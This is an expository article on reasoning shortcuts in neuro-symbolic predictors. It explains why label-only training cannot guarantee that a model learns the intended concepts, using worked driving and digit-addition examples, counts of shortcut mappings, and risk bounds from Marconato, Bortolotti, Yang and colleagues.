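# Reasoning shortcuts and statistical learning: why label data alone cannot show that a model has learned the right concepts

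## Learning concepts from labels only

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine learning system in which a neural network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into values for a short list of named concepts, and fixed logical rules turn those values into a label. In a driving system, the concepts might be "red light" and "pedestrian", and the label "stop" or "go". One attraction is that the system's decisions comply with the rules. Users also hope to read the concepts as an explanation of the label and to reuse them in another task with other rules.

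Training data usually gives the right label for each input but no information about the concepts. The model can therefore give a concept values that don't match its name, as long as the rules still lead to the right label. A *reasoning shortcut* is a way of assigning values to concepts that gives the right labels under the rules but differs from the *intended concepts*, which are the values that are true of the input when the concept names are taken literally. Checking the labels does not reveal a shortcut. Whether labelled examples can determine what the concepts mean depends on the rules, the data and the network, and researchers have studied this question using statistical learning theory.

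### From input to label

The learned part of the predictor is the *concept extractor*. For each input x, it outputs a probability distribution over *concept vectors*. A concept vector assigns a value to every concept, such as (red light = 1, pedestrian = 0). People specify the *rules* in advance, and training does not change them. Perhaps the best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which extends a probabilistic logic programming language with predicates that a neural network computes. This lets a developer train the network through the logic, using examples of the final answer.

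Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues point out in their July 2026 overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that annotating individual concepts can be expensive, so most neuro-symbolic predictors train only on labels, the final answers. For a dashcam picture, an annotator makes one judgement to give the label and another for every concept on the list. Without the concept annotations, the concepts are latent variables, quantities inside the model whose correct values are not in the training data.

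To learn from labels, training needs the probability that the model as a whole gives to a label y. This is the total probability of all the concept vectors compatible with that label:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every concept vector c from which the rules derive y.

(If the rules leave several labels open for one concept vector, DeepProbLog splits that vector's probability equally among them.) Training then adjusts the extractor to make the average log-likelihood of the n training labels as large as possible:

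L = (1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over the examples i = 1, …, n.

Suppose a dashcam image shows a red light and an empty road, and its label is "stop". The rules require a stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. The extractor outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. If we write concept vectors as (red light, pedestrian), then (1, 0) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, (1, 1) has 0.18, (0, 1) has 0.02 and (0, 0) has 0.08. The first three lead to "stop", so the label has probability 0.92, with natural logarithm −0.083. A second image shows a clear road and has the label "go", and the extractor outputs 0.3 and 0.1 for it. Only (0, 0) leads to "go", with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and logarithm −0.462. The average log-likelihood over the two images is about −0.273. Its maximum is 0, which the model reaches when it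 puts all the probability for each image on concept vectors compatible with that image's label.

The same arithmetic shows how little the label constrains the concepts. Raising the pedestrian probability in the first image from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the probability of "stop" from 0.92 to 0.95, so the likelihood improves even though there is no pedestrian. Swapping the two outputs, so that the red light gets 0.2 and the pedestrian gets 0.9, leaves the probability of "stop" at 0.92 but lowers the probability of the correct concept vector (1, 0) from 0.72 to 0.02.

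Other designs use the rules differently. The Semantic Loss adds a penalty during training when the network's concepts and labels conflict with the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Abductive Learning works backwards from the label. It searches for a concept vector that fits the label and lies close to the network's current output, then trains the network on that vector as if an annotator had supplied it. These designs can disagree when the extractor spreads its probability over several concept vectors. When it puts all the probability on one, as Marconato and colleagues note, each design gives a label compatible with the rules. Changing the design therefore does not avoid a shortcut that assigns definite but wrong concepts.

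### Two small examples

The driving example (example A from here on) is a simplified version of a task from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may go otherwise. The two yes/no concepts give four possible concept vectors. One leads to "go" and the other three lead to "stop".

A *concept mapping* is a function from the intended concept values to the values the model predicts. The correct mapping is the identity, which leaves every value as it is. The mapping in the table instead maps every pedestrian to a red light. The last two columns concern an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people.

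| In the image | Intended (red light, pedestrian) | Shortcut's output | Car's label, either way | Ambulance, intended concepts | Ambulance, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | go | go | go |
| Red light only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | stop | stop | **go** |

For the car, the shortcut produces the right label in all four rows. These rows cover every combination, so more dashcam images would not contradict it. The shortcut causes harm when someone reuses the extractor in a different system. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine moving it from a car to an ambulance. A person stands in the road, but the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian". The ambulance's rules sensibly allow it to pass a red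 light when the road is clear, so it drives on. The extractor already had this fault while the car was passing all its tests.

Example B is a digit reader. Its input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, and the label is their sum. The training data contain only two kinds of pairs: a 4 with a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 with a 2, labelled 5. The reader has a *shared extractor*, which applies the same function to each image separately, so it reads a given image the same way whether it is on the left or the right.

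| Image of | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shortcut's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Under the shortcut, the first pair gives 3 + 6 = 9 and the second gives 1 + 4 = 5. Both sums match the labels, so the log-likelihood is at its maximum of 0. If the extractor instead gave every digit the same probability, the average log-likelihood would be about −2.56, because ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9 and six add up to 5. Training therefore strongly pushes the extractor away from uniform guessing, but nothing in the labels pushes it toward the intended reading rather than the shortcut. If the image of 4 is paired with the image of 2, however, the shortcut gives 3 + 4 = 7 instead of the correct sum, 6.

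The gap in example B comes partly from the data. The *support*, the set of concept combinations that occur with positive probability, contains only (4, 5) and (3, 2). An image of 4 next to an image of 2 would have exposed the error. In example A, the shortcut remains possible even if the support is complete.

Shortcuts can do harm even when a model isn't reused under new rules. If the affected car stops for a pedestrian and an engineer asks why, the model's explanation will be a red light that isn't there. Formal verification, in which engineers try to prove a property such as "the vehicle always stops for pedestrians", relies on an extractor to define "pedestrian". If the extractor has learned the wrong concept, the proof doesn't show that the vehicle will stop for real pedestrians. However, Marconato and colleagues state that shortcuts do no harm where the only goal is accurate labels that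 obey the rules. For example, a digit reader that will only ever add the same pairs can misread the digits as long as its sums are correct.

### How the problem came to light

In an ordinary logic program, the programmer names a predicate and uses it in line with that name, so name and meaning agree from the start. It is easy to expect the same when a neural network supplies the predicate. The 2026 overview traces early observations of shortcuts to the DeepProbLog work of 2018 and to studies by other groups in 2020 and 2021. Few people were alarmed at first. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, describe a loose consensus at the time that the rules ensure good concepts, and that any trouble with the concepts is a "learning artifact".

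*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut". The paper is about training predictors on a sequence of tasks so that concepts carry over from one to the next. In one of its examples of a reasoning shortcut, a model must decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains grey and red objects, and the second contains green and blue ones. A model can map the four colours to only two concepts and answer correctly in both tasks, but then do poorly on later ones. The paper also reports that DeepProbLog learned a reasoning shortcut in practice, on a version of the digit task restricted to four kinds of sum.

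Later the same year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* formally defined a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that reaches the maximum log-likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concept distribution. A half-trained network also gets concepts wrong, but better optimisation or more examples can in principle fix it. By requiring maximum likelihood, the definition singles out errors that these remedies are not enough to fix. How common such errors are outside benchmarks is much less certain, since the published cases come largely from research tasks and the overview calls the real-world frequency difficult to gauge.

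The overview places all this within an older question, the symbol grounding problem. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine can have meaning independent of the people who interpret them. He gave the example of someone who knows no Chinese using a Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he aimed the criticism at purely symbolic AI and thought that a hybrid of symbolic and neural methods could answer it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that, in this hybrid, sensory representations ground a set of elementary symbols and the other symbols are composed from them.

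A neuro-symbolic predictor has roughly this form, so shortcuts are awkward for the proposal. In example A, the symbol "red light" is connected to the camera image, but to the wrong things. This problem is narrower than the philosophical question of how anything can be *about* anything else. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) makes a similar distinction, noting that Harnad's definition concerns physical reference and does not specifically address the general problem of aboutness. Work on shortcuts keeps to the narrower problem. It assumes that there is a true answer to whether the image contains a pedestrian, and examines whether the model's concept agrees with it.

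### Three assumptions about the data

To prove anything about shortcuts one needs a description of where inputs, concepts and labels come from. Most of the theory uses three assumptions.

*The label depends on the input only through the concepts.* Once the digits are known, the handwriting does not affect the sum. The overview calls this completeness. It fails if the list of concepts omits one that the label depends on, for instance if some cars in the driving data stopped for a stop sign and "stop sign" is not on the list.

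*The input fixes the concepts.* Exactly one concept vector is true for each image. A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 violates this requirement. The 2023 formalisation expresses it by assuming that an invertible function generates each image from its concepts and from elements of style such as handwriting, so the concepts can be recovered from the image.

*The concepts determine the label.* Any two digits have one sum. In the 2023 paper, the driving rule is a one-way implication, "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, then stop", which does not determine the label when there is neither. Example A follows the overview, where the rule is an equivalence. The car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, so each of the four concept vectors has a single label.

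Marconato and colleagues report in the overview that completeness underlies all the theoretical work on shortcuts, and that the other two assumptions hold for the digit and driving tasks and for many common datasets. Assuming that the image fixes the concepts is surely an idealisation for dashcam footage with glare and half-hidden pedestrians. But all three assumptions make the learner's task easier by removing ambiguous images and noisy labels, and the theory usually also assumes that the predictor has the correct rules. Both shortcuts above exist even under these conditions. They require only that the rules allow a correct label to follow from a wrong concept vector, and that the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment.

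### Risk and the number of examples

The remaining tools come from statistical learning theory. A *loss* measures how bad a single prediction is. The log loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Expected risk* is the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, which nobody can observe directly, and *empirical risk* is the average loss on the sample. *Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing an available model with the lowest empirical risk. With the log loss on labels, the empirical risk is the negative of the average log-likelihood, so minimising it is the training procedure already described. For the two dashcam images above, this empirical risk is 0.273.

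A model can have a low empirical risk but a high expected risk, since it may fit its sample by luck or by memorising it. A *sample-complexity bound* gives a number of examples m that is large enough to limit how often this happens. With m examples, the chosen model has an expected risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated probability of failure.

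For example, suppose a model gives the wrong label on 10% of inputs. The probability that it labels m independent examples correctly is 0.9^m, which drops below 1% at m = 44. If there are 1,000 such models, the probability that at least one of them labels every example correctly is at most 1,000 times as large, and 110 examples bring it below 1%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so the theory replaces the number of models with a measure of how varied the network's possible functions are.

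A neuro-symbolic predictor has two risks. *Label risk* is the expected loss of its label predictions, and *concept risk* is the expected loss of its concept predictions, measured against the intended concepts. Training can only lower the label risk, because the data contain only labels. For learnability, however, Marconato and colleagues require a number of labelled examples that makes the concept risk small with high probability. The calculation with 44 and 110 examples does not provide such a number, because it rules out only candidates that make a label mistake. On the pairs of example B, the shortcut reader has a label risk of 0 under the zero-one loss and a concept risk of 1, since it misreads all four digits. It passes m examples with probability 1 to the power m, which is 1 for every m.

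## Why the likelihood of the labels cannot single out the intended concepts

In examples A and B, no number of labelled examples can rule out a shortcut. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Concepts are *identifiable* if the distribution of inputs and labels, together with the rules and the set of functions the network can learn, leaves only one possible assignment of concepts to inputs. A model that fits the labels perfectly must then have the intended concepts. Without identifiability, a model can fit the labels perfectly and still have learned a shortcut. In small tasks, one can count the shortcuts exactly.

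### What a perfect fit requires

Training maximises the average log-likelihood on a sample. To see what unlimited data would achieve, replace the sample average with the average over the whole distribution of inputs and labels. For one input x, write p* for the true distribution of its label and p for the model's. The expected log-likelihood then splits into two parts:

E[log p(y | x)] = −H(p*) − KL(p* ‖ p).

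The entropy H measures how unpredictable the label remains once the input is known, and it does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the model's label distribution is from the true one. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. A model therefore reaches the maximum exactly when its label distribution equals the true one on all inputs except a set with total probability zero. Marconato and colleagues include this as a theorem in their 2026 overview.

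In examples A and B each image has one correct label, so H and the maximum are both 0. The extractor that gave "stop" a probability of 0.92 on the first dashcam image has a divergence of −log 0.92 = 0.083 there, which is the most that further training can gain on this image.

This condition concerns label probabilities only. The probability of a label is a sum over the concept vectors that lead to it, so different distributions over those vectors can give the same label probability. In example A, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lead to "stop". If we change a perfect extractor's output on images that show a pedestrian and no red light, so that it puts all its probability on (1, 0) instead of (0, 1), then in the sum for "stop" the term for (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0 and the term for (1, 0) rises from 0 to 1. All label probabilities stay the same, so the altered model also has maximum likelihood, even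 though it gets the concepts wrong on every one of those images.

The argument has four premises:

1. The label depends on the input only through the concepts.
2. The model applies the same rules that produced the labels.
3. At least two concept vectors lead to the same label.
4. The network can represent the altered extractor.

If these premises hold, more than one extractor has the highest likelihood, whatever the size of the dataset or the training algorithm. The wrong concept vector doesn't have to occur in the data, as long as the rules give it the same label as the correct one. For example, the shortcut in example B reads the pair (4, 5) as (3, 6), which is not among the training pairs, but the rules also give 3 + 6 the label 9.

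### More labels and held-out labels

A standard way to compare two models is to divide the likelihood of one by the likelihood of the other. For the shortcut and the correct model, after n examples, this ratio is

Π p_shortcut(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p_correct(yᵢ | xᵢ), multiplied over i = 1, …, n.

Every factor in the likelihood ratio between the shortcut and the correct model is 1, so the ratio stays at 1 however many examples there are, and the labels never provide evidence against the shortcut. By contrast, if a model gives each correct label a probability of only 0.9, its ratio to the correct model after n examples is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks quickly.

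In Bayesian terms, the data leave the odds between the two models unchanged. Any reason to prefer the intended concepts must therefore come from something other than the labels, such as an assumption made in advance, further information about the concepts, or a tendency of the training procedure to reach one solution rather than another.

Developers usually check a model on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. This exposes memorisation but not a shortcut of this kind. The shortcut and the correct model give the same label probabilities on almost every input from the distribution, so they score the same on accuracy, log loss and any other metric that depends only on label probabilities. Splitting the data differently does not change this.

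A test set can separate the two models if it contains concept combinations that the training distribution lacks, such as the 4 next to the 2 in example B. In example A, the training distribution already contains every combination.

### Counting the shortcuts

The theory counts concept mappings rather than networks, because infinitely many parameter settings of a network can give the same reading of the concepts. An extractor's mapping gives, for each intended concept vector g, the extractor's average output over all images with that g. The mapping is deterministic if, for every g, this average puts all its probability on one concept vector. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues show that deterministic extractors that treat all images with the same g alike correspond one to one with deterministic mappings, which reduces the problem to a finite list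 of mappings.

A mapping α is *valid* if it yields the correct label on every concept combination that occurs in the data. Write β(c) for the label that the rules derive from the concept vector c. The number of deterministic shortcuts is

Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support] − 1, summed over every mapping α that the network can learn.

The bracket equals 1 for a valid mapping and 0 for any other. The final −1 removes the identity, which is always valid but isn't a shortcut, so any value above zero means the task has shortcuts. The overview's text gives the threshold as "greater than 1", but that fits the 2023 version of the formula, which doesn't subtract the identity.

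Four ingredients determine the result:

- *The rules* enter as β. The more concept vectors share a label, the more mappings are valid.
- *The support* determines how many combinations a mapping has to get right. A combination that never occurs imposes no condition.
- *The training objective* supplies the condition inside the bracket, because maximum label likelihood requires correct labels and nothing else. An objective that also penalised wrong concepts on some annotated images would add a second condition.
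- *The learnable mappings* are the ones in the sum. If the design of the network excludes a mapping, it drops out of the count even if it would fit every label.

Valid mappings are easiest to count when the support is complete and the extractor is unrestricted, meaning that it can learn any mapping. Suppose the rules assign M concept vectors to a label. A valid mapping must send each of these vectors to one of the same M vectors, and each can go to any of them independently of the others, so there are M to the power M possibilities. Marconato and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, multiply these numbers over all the labels to get the total number of valid mappings.

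In example A, only (0, 0) leads to "go", so it must map to itself. Each of the other three vectors can map to any of the three that lead to "stop", so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings are valid, and 26 of those are shortcuts. One is the mapping from the earlier table, which reports every pedestrian as a red light. Another swaps the two concepts when only one is present, and a third reports both a red light and a pedestrian whenever the label is "stop".

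The number grows quickly with M. A label with two concept vectors contributes a factor of 4, one with four contributes 256, and one with five contributes 3,125. The product equals 1 only if every label has exactly one concept vector. In that case, anyone who knows the label can work out the concepts, so label data gives the same information as concept data. Marconato and colleagues observe that neuro-symbolic tasks rarely meet this condition.

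The exclusive-or of two bits illustrates the effect of restricting the extractor. The input is an image of two bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Each label has two possible concept vectors, so with full support and an unrestricted extractor there are 2² × 2² = 16 valid mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. Some shortcuts lose information. For instance, a model can output (0, 0) whenever the bits are equal and (0, 1) whenever they differ, so its first concept is always 0.

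Now suppose the network has to read each bit separately, without seeing the other. It can no longer read a bit as a constant, because the predicted label would not change when that bit does. It must therefore read each bit correctly or flip it. Flipping only one bit makes every predicted label wrong, so the network must flip both or neither. These two valid mappings reduce the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1. The remaining shortcut gets every bit in every image wrong. More images would not rule it out, because flipping both bits never changes their exclusive-or.

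If a label gives the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd), four concept vectors match each label. An unrestricted extractor then has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings that give the correct labels. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task using a small network and only the labels, the model fitted the labels with concepts that did not match the bits.

Example B has incomplete support and a shared extractor. The extractor must assign the images of 4 and 5 two values that add up to 9, which it can do in 10 ways, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The values for the images of 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which can happen in 6 ways. The pairs have no digit in common, so the two choices are independent and there are 10 × 6 = 60 valid mappings, 59 of which are shortcuts. These numbers cover only the four digits that occur in the data. The data don't constrain the values for images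 of the other six digits, so including them would multiply the 60 by a million.

| Task | Combinations in the data | Extractor | Valid mappings | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | all 4 | unrestricted | 1 × 27 = 27 | 26 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | all 4 | unrestricted | 4 × 4 = 16 | 15 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | all 4 | reads each bit separately | 2 | 1 |
| Parity of three bits | all 8 | unrestricted | 256 × 256 = 65,536 | 65,535 |
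| Example B | 2 pairs | shared | 10 × 6 = 60 | 59 |

The counts are the same for all the predictor designs described earlier, because they concern extractors that commit to a single concept vector.

### Extractors that spread their probability

An extractor can also divide its probability among several concept vectors. Suppose that in example A it assigns probability 1 to a red light and 0.5 to a pedestrian on every image that calls for a stop. It then puts half of its probability on (1, 0) and half on (1, 1). Both vectors lead to "stop", so the label has probability 1 and the likelihood is at its maximum. The extractor has in effect mixed two valid mappings.

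For DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, Marconato and colleagues prove that any mixture of valid mappings also reaches the maximum likelihood. For tasks where the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, they also prove the converse, that every model with maximum likelihood is such a mixture. A single deterministic shortcut therefore creates infinitely many probabilistic ones, because the model can mix it with the identity mapping in any proportion.

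However, a given network cannot represent every mixture. DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent given the image. An even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would need a probability of 0.5 for each concept, and independence would then put 0.25 on each of the four vectors. Since (0, 0) leads to "go", the probability of "stop" would drop to 0.75.

If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, we need a further condition, called *extremality*, to conclude that it has no probabilistic ones either. Suppose we mix two concept vectors that lead to different labels, with weights λ and 1 − λ, where 0 < λ < 1. Extremality requires the most probable label under the mixture to have a lower probability than the most probable label under at least one of the two vectors alone. In example A, (0, 0) gives "go" with probability 1 and (1, 0) gives "stop" with probability 1. A mixture with weights 0.7 and 0.3 gives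 "go" with probability only 0.7, so mixing the two vectors lowers the likelihood.

If the model instead rounded the extractor's output to the single most probable concept vector before applying the rules, the same mixture would give "go" with probability 1. An extractor could then put 0.3 of its probability on a wrong vector and still fit the labels perfectly, so a perfect fit would not guarantee correct concept probabilities. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss satisfy extremality. According to the overview, Logic Tensor Networks do too if they build their fuzzy "and" and "or" from t-norms and t-conorms, the standard families of such operators.

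The theorem comes from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025). It applies here with fixed rules and under the three assumptions about the data. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, any predictor that satisfies extremality and reaches maximum likelihood has learned the intended concepts, which also rules out probabilistic shortcuts.

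The reason is easiest to see for DeepProbLog. If the model assigns probability 1 to the correct label, then every concept vector to which the extractor assigns positive probability leads to that label. Choosing any one of these vectors for each intended vector gives a deterministic valid mapping. If the identity is the only such mapping, the only possible choice is the intended vector, so the extractor assigns it probability 1.

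This reasoning assumes that the network can learn the deterministic mapping as well as the mixture. If a network could learn only two extractors for example A, the correct one and the one that always gives a pedestrian probability 0.5 at a stop, it would have no deterministic shortcut, but the second extractor would still fit every label. Bortolotti and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the network can represent any function. Anyone applying the theorem to a more limited network has to check that excluding the deterministic shortcuts also excludes their mixtures.

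### What it takes to reach zero

The theorem rarely applies to an unrestricted extractor, because the number of shortcuts is zero only if the support is complete and every label has a single concept vector. Otherwise, the mapping can always change some vector without affecting any label in the data. The theorem becomes useful when something limits the mappings, such as the design of the network or an extra term in the training objective.

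The count for example A relies on complete support, which is the most favourable case. Suppose the dashcam data never show a red light and a pedestrian together. A valid mapping can then send (1, 1) to any of the four concept vectors instead of three, so there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 valid mappings, 35 of which are shortcuts. Three of the 35 are correct on every image in the data and wrong only on the missing combination. They count as shortcuts because the definition compares a mapping with the identity on all combinations, including those absent from the data. A network might learn the two concepts well from separate images and still fail when they appear together.

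Assuming an unrestricted extractor has the opposite effect, giving more shortcuts than many actual networks would have. Suppose the output of one part of the network in example A depended only on traffic lights, and the output of another part only on people. The image of a clear road must still lead to "go", so each part must output 0 when its object is absent. An image with only a red light must lead to "stop", so the first part must output 1 for a red light, and for the same reason the second must output 1 for a pedestrian. Only the identity mapping meets these conditions, so the same rules and the same four combinations now give zero shortcuts instead of 26, and the labels determine the concepts.

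Such a separation is easy to build when the input comes as two separate images, as in the digit task. It is much harder in a street scene, because someone has to decide which part of the picture each half of the network receives, and that decision already depends on knowing where the traffic lights and pedestrians are.

In the digit task, if the data contain all hundred pairs of digits and the network looks at both images together, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸ valid mappings. With a shared extractor, the same task has no shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues used this shared-extractor version to check their theory. They trained DeepProbLog with the correct rules, and it reached F1 scores of 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

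They then kept the images and the shared extractor but changed the label to whether the sum is odd or even. A reader now fits all the labels if it keeps the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit. Each option allows 5¹⁰ mappings, because each of the ten digits can go to any of five values, so about 19.5 million mappings are valid in total. The label score was 0.99 this time, but the concept score fell to 0.43. This fall fits the theory well, since the images and extractor design were unchanged and the label predictions were just as accurate.

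The theorem also assumes that the concepts determine the label. Suppose a single concept has the values red, green and amber. The rules require cars to stop at red and go at green, and they allow both at amber, where cars in the data stop half of the time. The identity is the only deterministic mapping that reproduces these label distributions. But an extractor could report every amber light as "red with probability 0.5, green with probability 0.5". Its label distribution at amber would be half "stop" and half "go", as in the data, so it would reach the maximum likelihood without ever outputting amber. This shortcut is not a combination of deterministic shortcuts, so a count of zero deterministic shortcuts does not rule it out. Marconato and colleagues prove that such optima can exist whenever the rules allow more than one label for the same concepts.

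All these results describe models that reach the maximum likelihood exactly, but training usually stops somewhat below it. The gap is small on the digit tasks. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments on the full BDD-OIA driving data, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog's label score was only 0.69. A theorem about perfect fits does not directly cover such a model. The model's concept errors may be a mixture of shortcuts and ordinary mistakes.

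### Learning the rules as well

So far the model has been given the correct rules. Many *concept-based models* learn the rules as well as the concepts, with the rules learned by, for example, a linear layer that computes the label from the concepts. Since nobody has named the concepts in advance, Bortolotti and colleagues accept a solution if it matches the true one after reordering the concepts and renaming the values within each concept, provided that the learned rules undo these changes. A model could use its first output for pedestrians and its second for red lights, write 0 for "present", and still count as correct if its rules used the same order and coding.

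A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a combination of extractor and learned rules that reaches maximum likelihood without matching the truth in this sense. The extractor, the rules, or both may be wrong. The number of deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts is the number of pairs of a concept mapping and a rule table that give correct labels on the support, minus the number of acceptable solutions.

In example A, a rule table assigns "go" or "stop" to each of the four concept vectors, which gives 2⁴ = 16 tables and 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs of a mapping and a table. If a table assigns "go" to k vectors, the mapping has k choices for a clear road and 4 − k choices for each of the three situations that call for a stop. There are four tables with k = 1, six with k = 2 and four with k = 3, which allow 27, 16 and 3 mappings per table, respectively. (With k = 0 or k = 4, every situation gets the same label,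 so no mapping works.) In total, 4 × 27 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 3 = 216 pairs work. Eight of them are acceptable solutions, because there are two ways to order the concepts and two ways to name the values of each. The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rules are fixed.

Part of this increase comes from how the shortcuts are counted. Two rule tables may differ only on a concept vector that the model never outputs, and this difference does not affect the model's behavior. Treating such tables as the same reduces the 208 joint shortcuts to 100. The reduction is larger in published counts. For the odd-or-even task with only a few small digits, Bortolotti and colleagues found 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones, but only about 127 joint ones when they ignored differences in unused entries of the rule table. Learning the rules makes the problem worse, but in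 this case it roughly doubles the number of solutions that actually differ.

The theorem about zero shortcuts carries over to learned rules. If there are no deterministic joint shortcuts and the learned layer satisfies extremality, every model that maximizes the likelihood has acceptable concepts and rules. A learned linear layer doesn't automatically satisfy extremality. Bortolotti and colleagues tested one after training it to near-maximum likelihood on digit addition. They compared pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and extremality held for 95% of the pairs. In the rest, the mixture exceeded the limit by at most 0.0014, so the layer nearly satisfied the condition.

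They also tested how a model with learned rules behaves when the data are incomplete. Their training set for the odd-or-even task contained pairs with two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. On these data, a model can reduce each digit to its parity (1 for odd, 0 for even) and subtract the second value from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for odd followed by even. For even followed by odd, it gives −1, which is not a valid label. A concept-based model supervised only by labels had a label score of 0.99 on new images of the three kinds of pairs it had seen, but 0.01 on the missing kind.

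## Label error and concept error: how far apart they can be

Counting valid mappings shows whether a task has shortcuts, but not how wrong a particular model's concepts are. The count also covers only models that fit the labels perfectly, and many trained networks don't. In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead subtract a model's label risk from its concept risk and look for conditions that keep the difference small.

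### Shortcut risk

Take an input x with the intended concept vector g and the label y. Under the log loss, the two risks are

label risk = E[−log p(y | x)] and concept risk = E[−log p(g | x)].

The *shortcut risk* is the concept risk minus the label risk. Yang and colleagues subtract the empirical label loss, measured on the training sample, so their version also rises when a network memorises its sample, and it can be negative by chance. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues subtract the expected label risk, so the result depends only on the model and the data distribution. The calculations below use the expected version unless they mention a sample.

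If every concept vector has exactly one label, the difference takes a simple form. A model that assigns the concepts g also assigns the label y, so the joint probability of g and y is just p(g | x). Dividing it by p(y | x) gives p(g | x, y), the probability of the intended concepts once the label is known. Therefore

shortcut risk = E[−log (p(g | x) / p(y | x))] = E[−log p(g | x, y)].

Since a probability is at most 1, this average is never negative. The concept risk is therefore the label risk plus the uncertainty about the concepts that remains once the label is known.

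For the dashcam image with a red light and an empty road, the extractor gave the correct vector (1, 0) a probability of 0.72 and "stop" a probability of 0.92. The concept loss is 0.33 and the label loss is 0.08. The difference, 0.25, is −log(0.72/0.92). Swapping the two outputs leaves the label loss at 0.08 but raises the difference to 3.83, because the correct vector now has a probability of 0.02. On the image of a clear road, the difference is 0 whatever the extractor outputs, since only (0, 0) leads to "go".

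The difference can be negative when the concepts and rules don't determine the label. In the traffic-light example where half of the cars stop at amber, a perfect extractor has a concept loss of 0 on amber images and a label loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is the lowest label loss possible on those images.

### How much the labels exclude

The size of the shortcut risk depends partly on how many concept vectors are compatible with each label. Yang and colleagues define the *knowledge complexity* D as the expected number of concept vectors that the label excludes:

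D = E[number of concept vectors from which the rules do not derive y].

If there are C concept vectors in total, C − D of them remain on average. The intended vector always remains, so D is at most C − 1. A high D means that the labels are informative about the concepts. Despite its name, D does not measure how long or intricate the rules are.

In example A, "go" excludes three of the four vectors and "stop" excludes one. If half of the images have the label "go", D is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, out of a maximum of 3. If 90% of them do, D rises to 2.8 under the same rules. Yang and colleagues intend D to depend on the data in this way. They point out that two digit images with a sum of 0 must both show 0, while a sum of 1 leaves open which image shows the 1. D also depends on the rules. A label of "false" fixes both inputs of an "or", but leaves two possibilities for an exclusive-or.

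For the sum of two uniformly distributed digits there are 100 concept vectors. One pair adds up to 0, two pairs add up to 1, and so on up to ten pairs for 9, after which the numbers fall again. A sum with n compatible pairs occurs with probability n/100, so the average number of pairs that remain is

(2 × (1² + 2² + … + 9²) + 10²) / 100 = 6.7.

The labels therefore exclude 93.3 pairs on average, out of a maximum of 99.

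This measure does not depend on which concept combinations produced the labels or on the design of the extractor, though both affect the number of shortcuts. Suppose the two pairs in example B are equally common. Their sums leave 10 and 6 candidate pairs, so the average is 8. If we add the pair (4, 2) with the same frequency, the average falls only to 7.7, but the number of valid mappings for the four digits falls from 60 to 6. When the data contain all hundred pairs, a shared extractor has no shortcuts, although D is still 5.7 below its maximum.

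### No upper limit

Yang and colleagues prove that the shortcut risk has no upper limit if D is less than C − 1 and the network can represent any function from inputs to distributions over concept vectors. An extractor can then have a label risk of 0 and an arbitrarily large concept risk.

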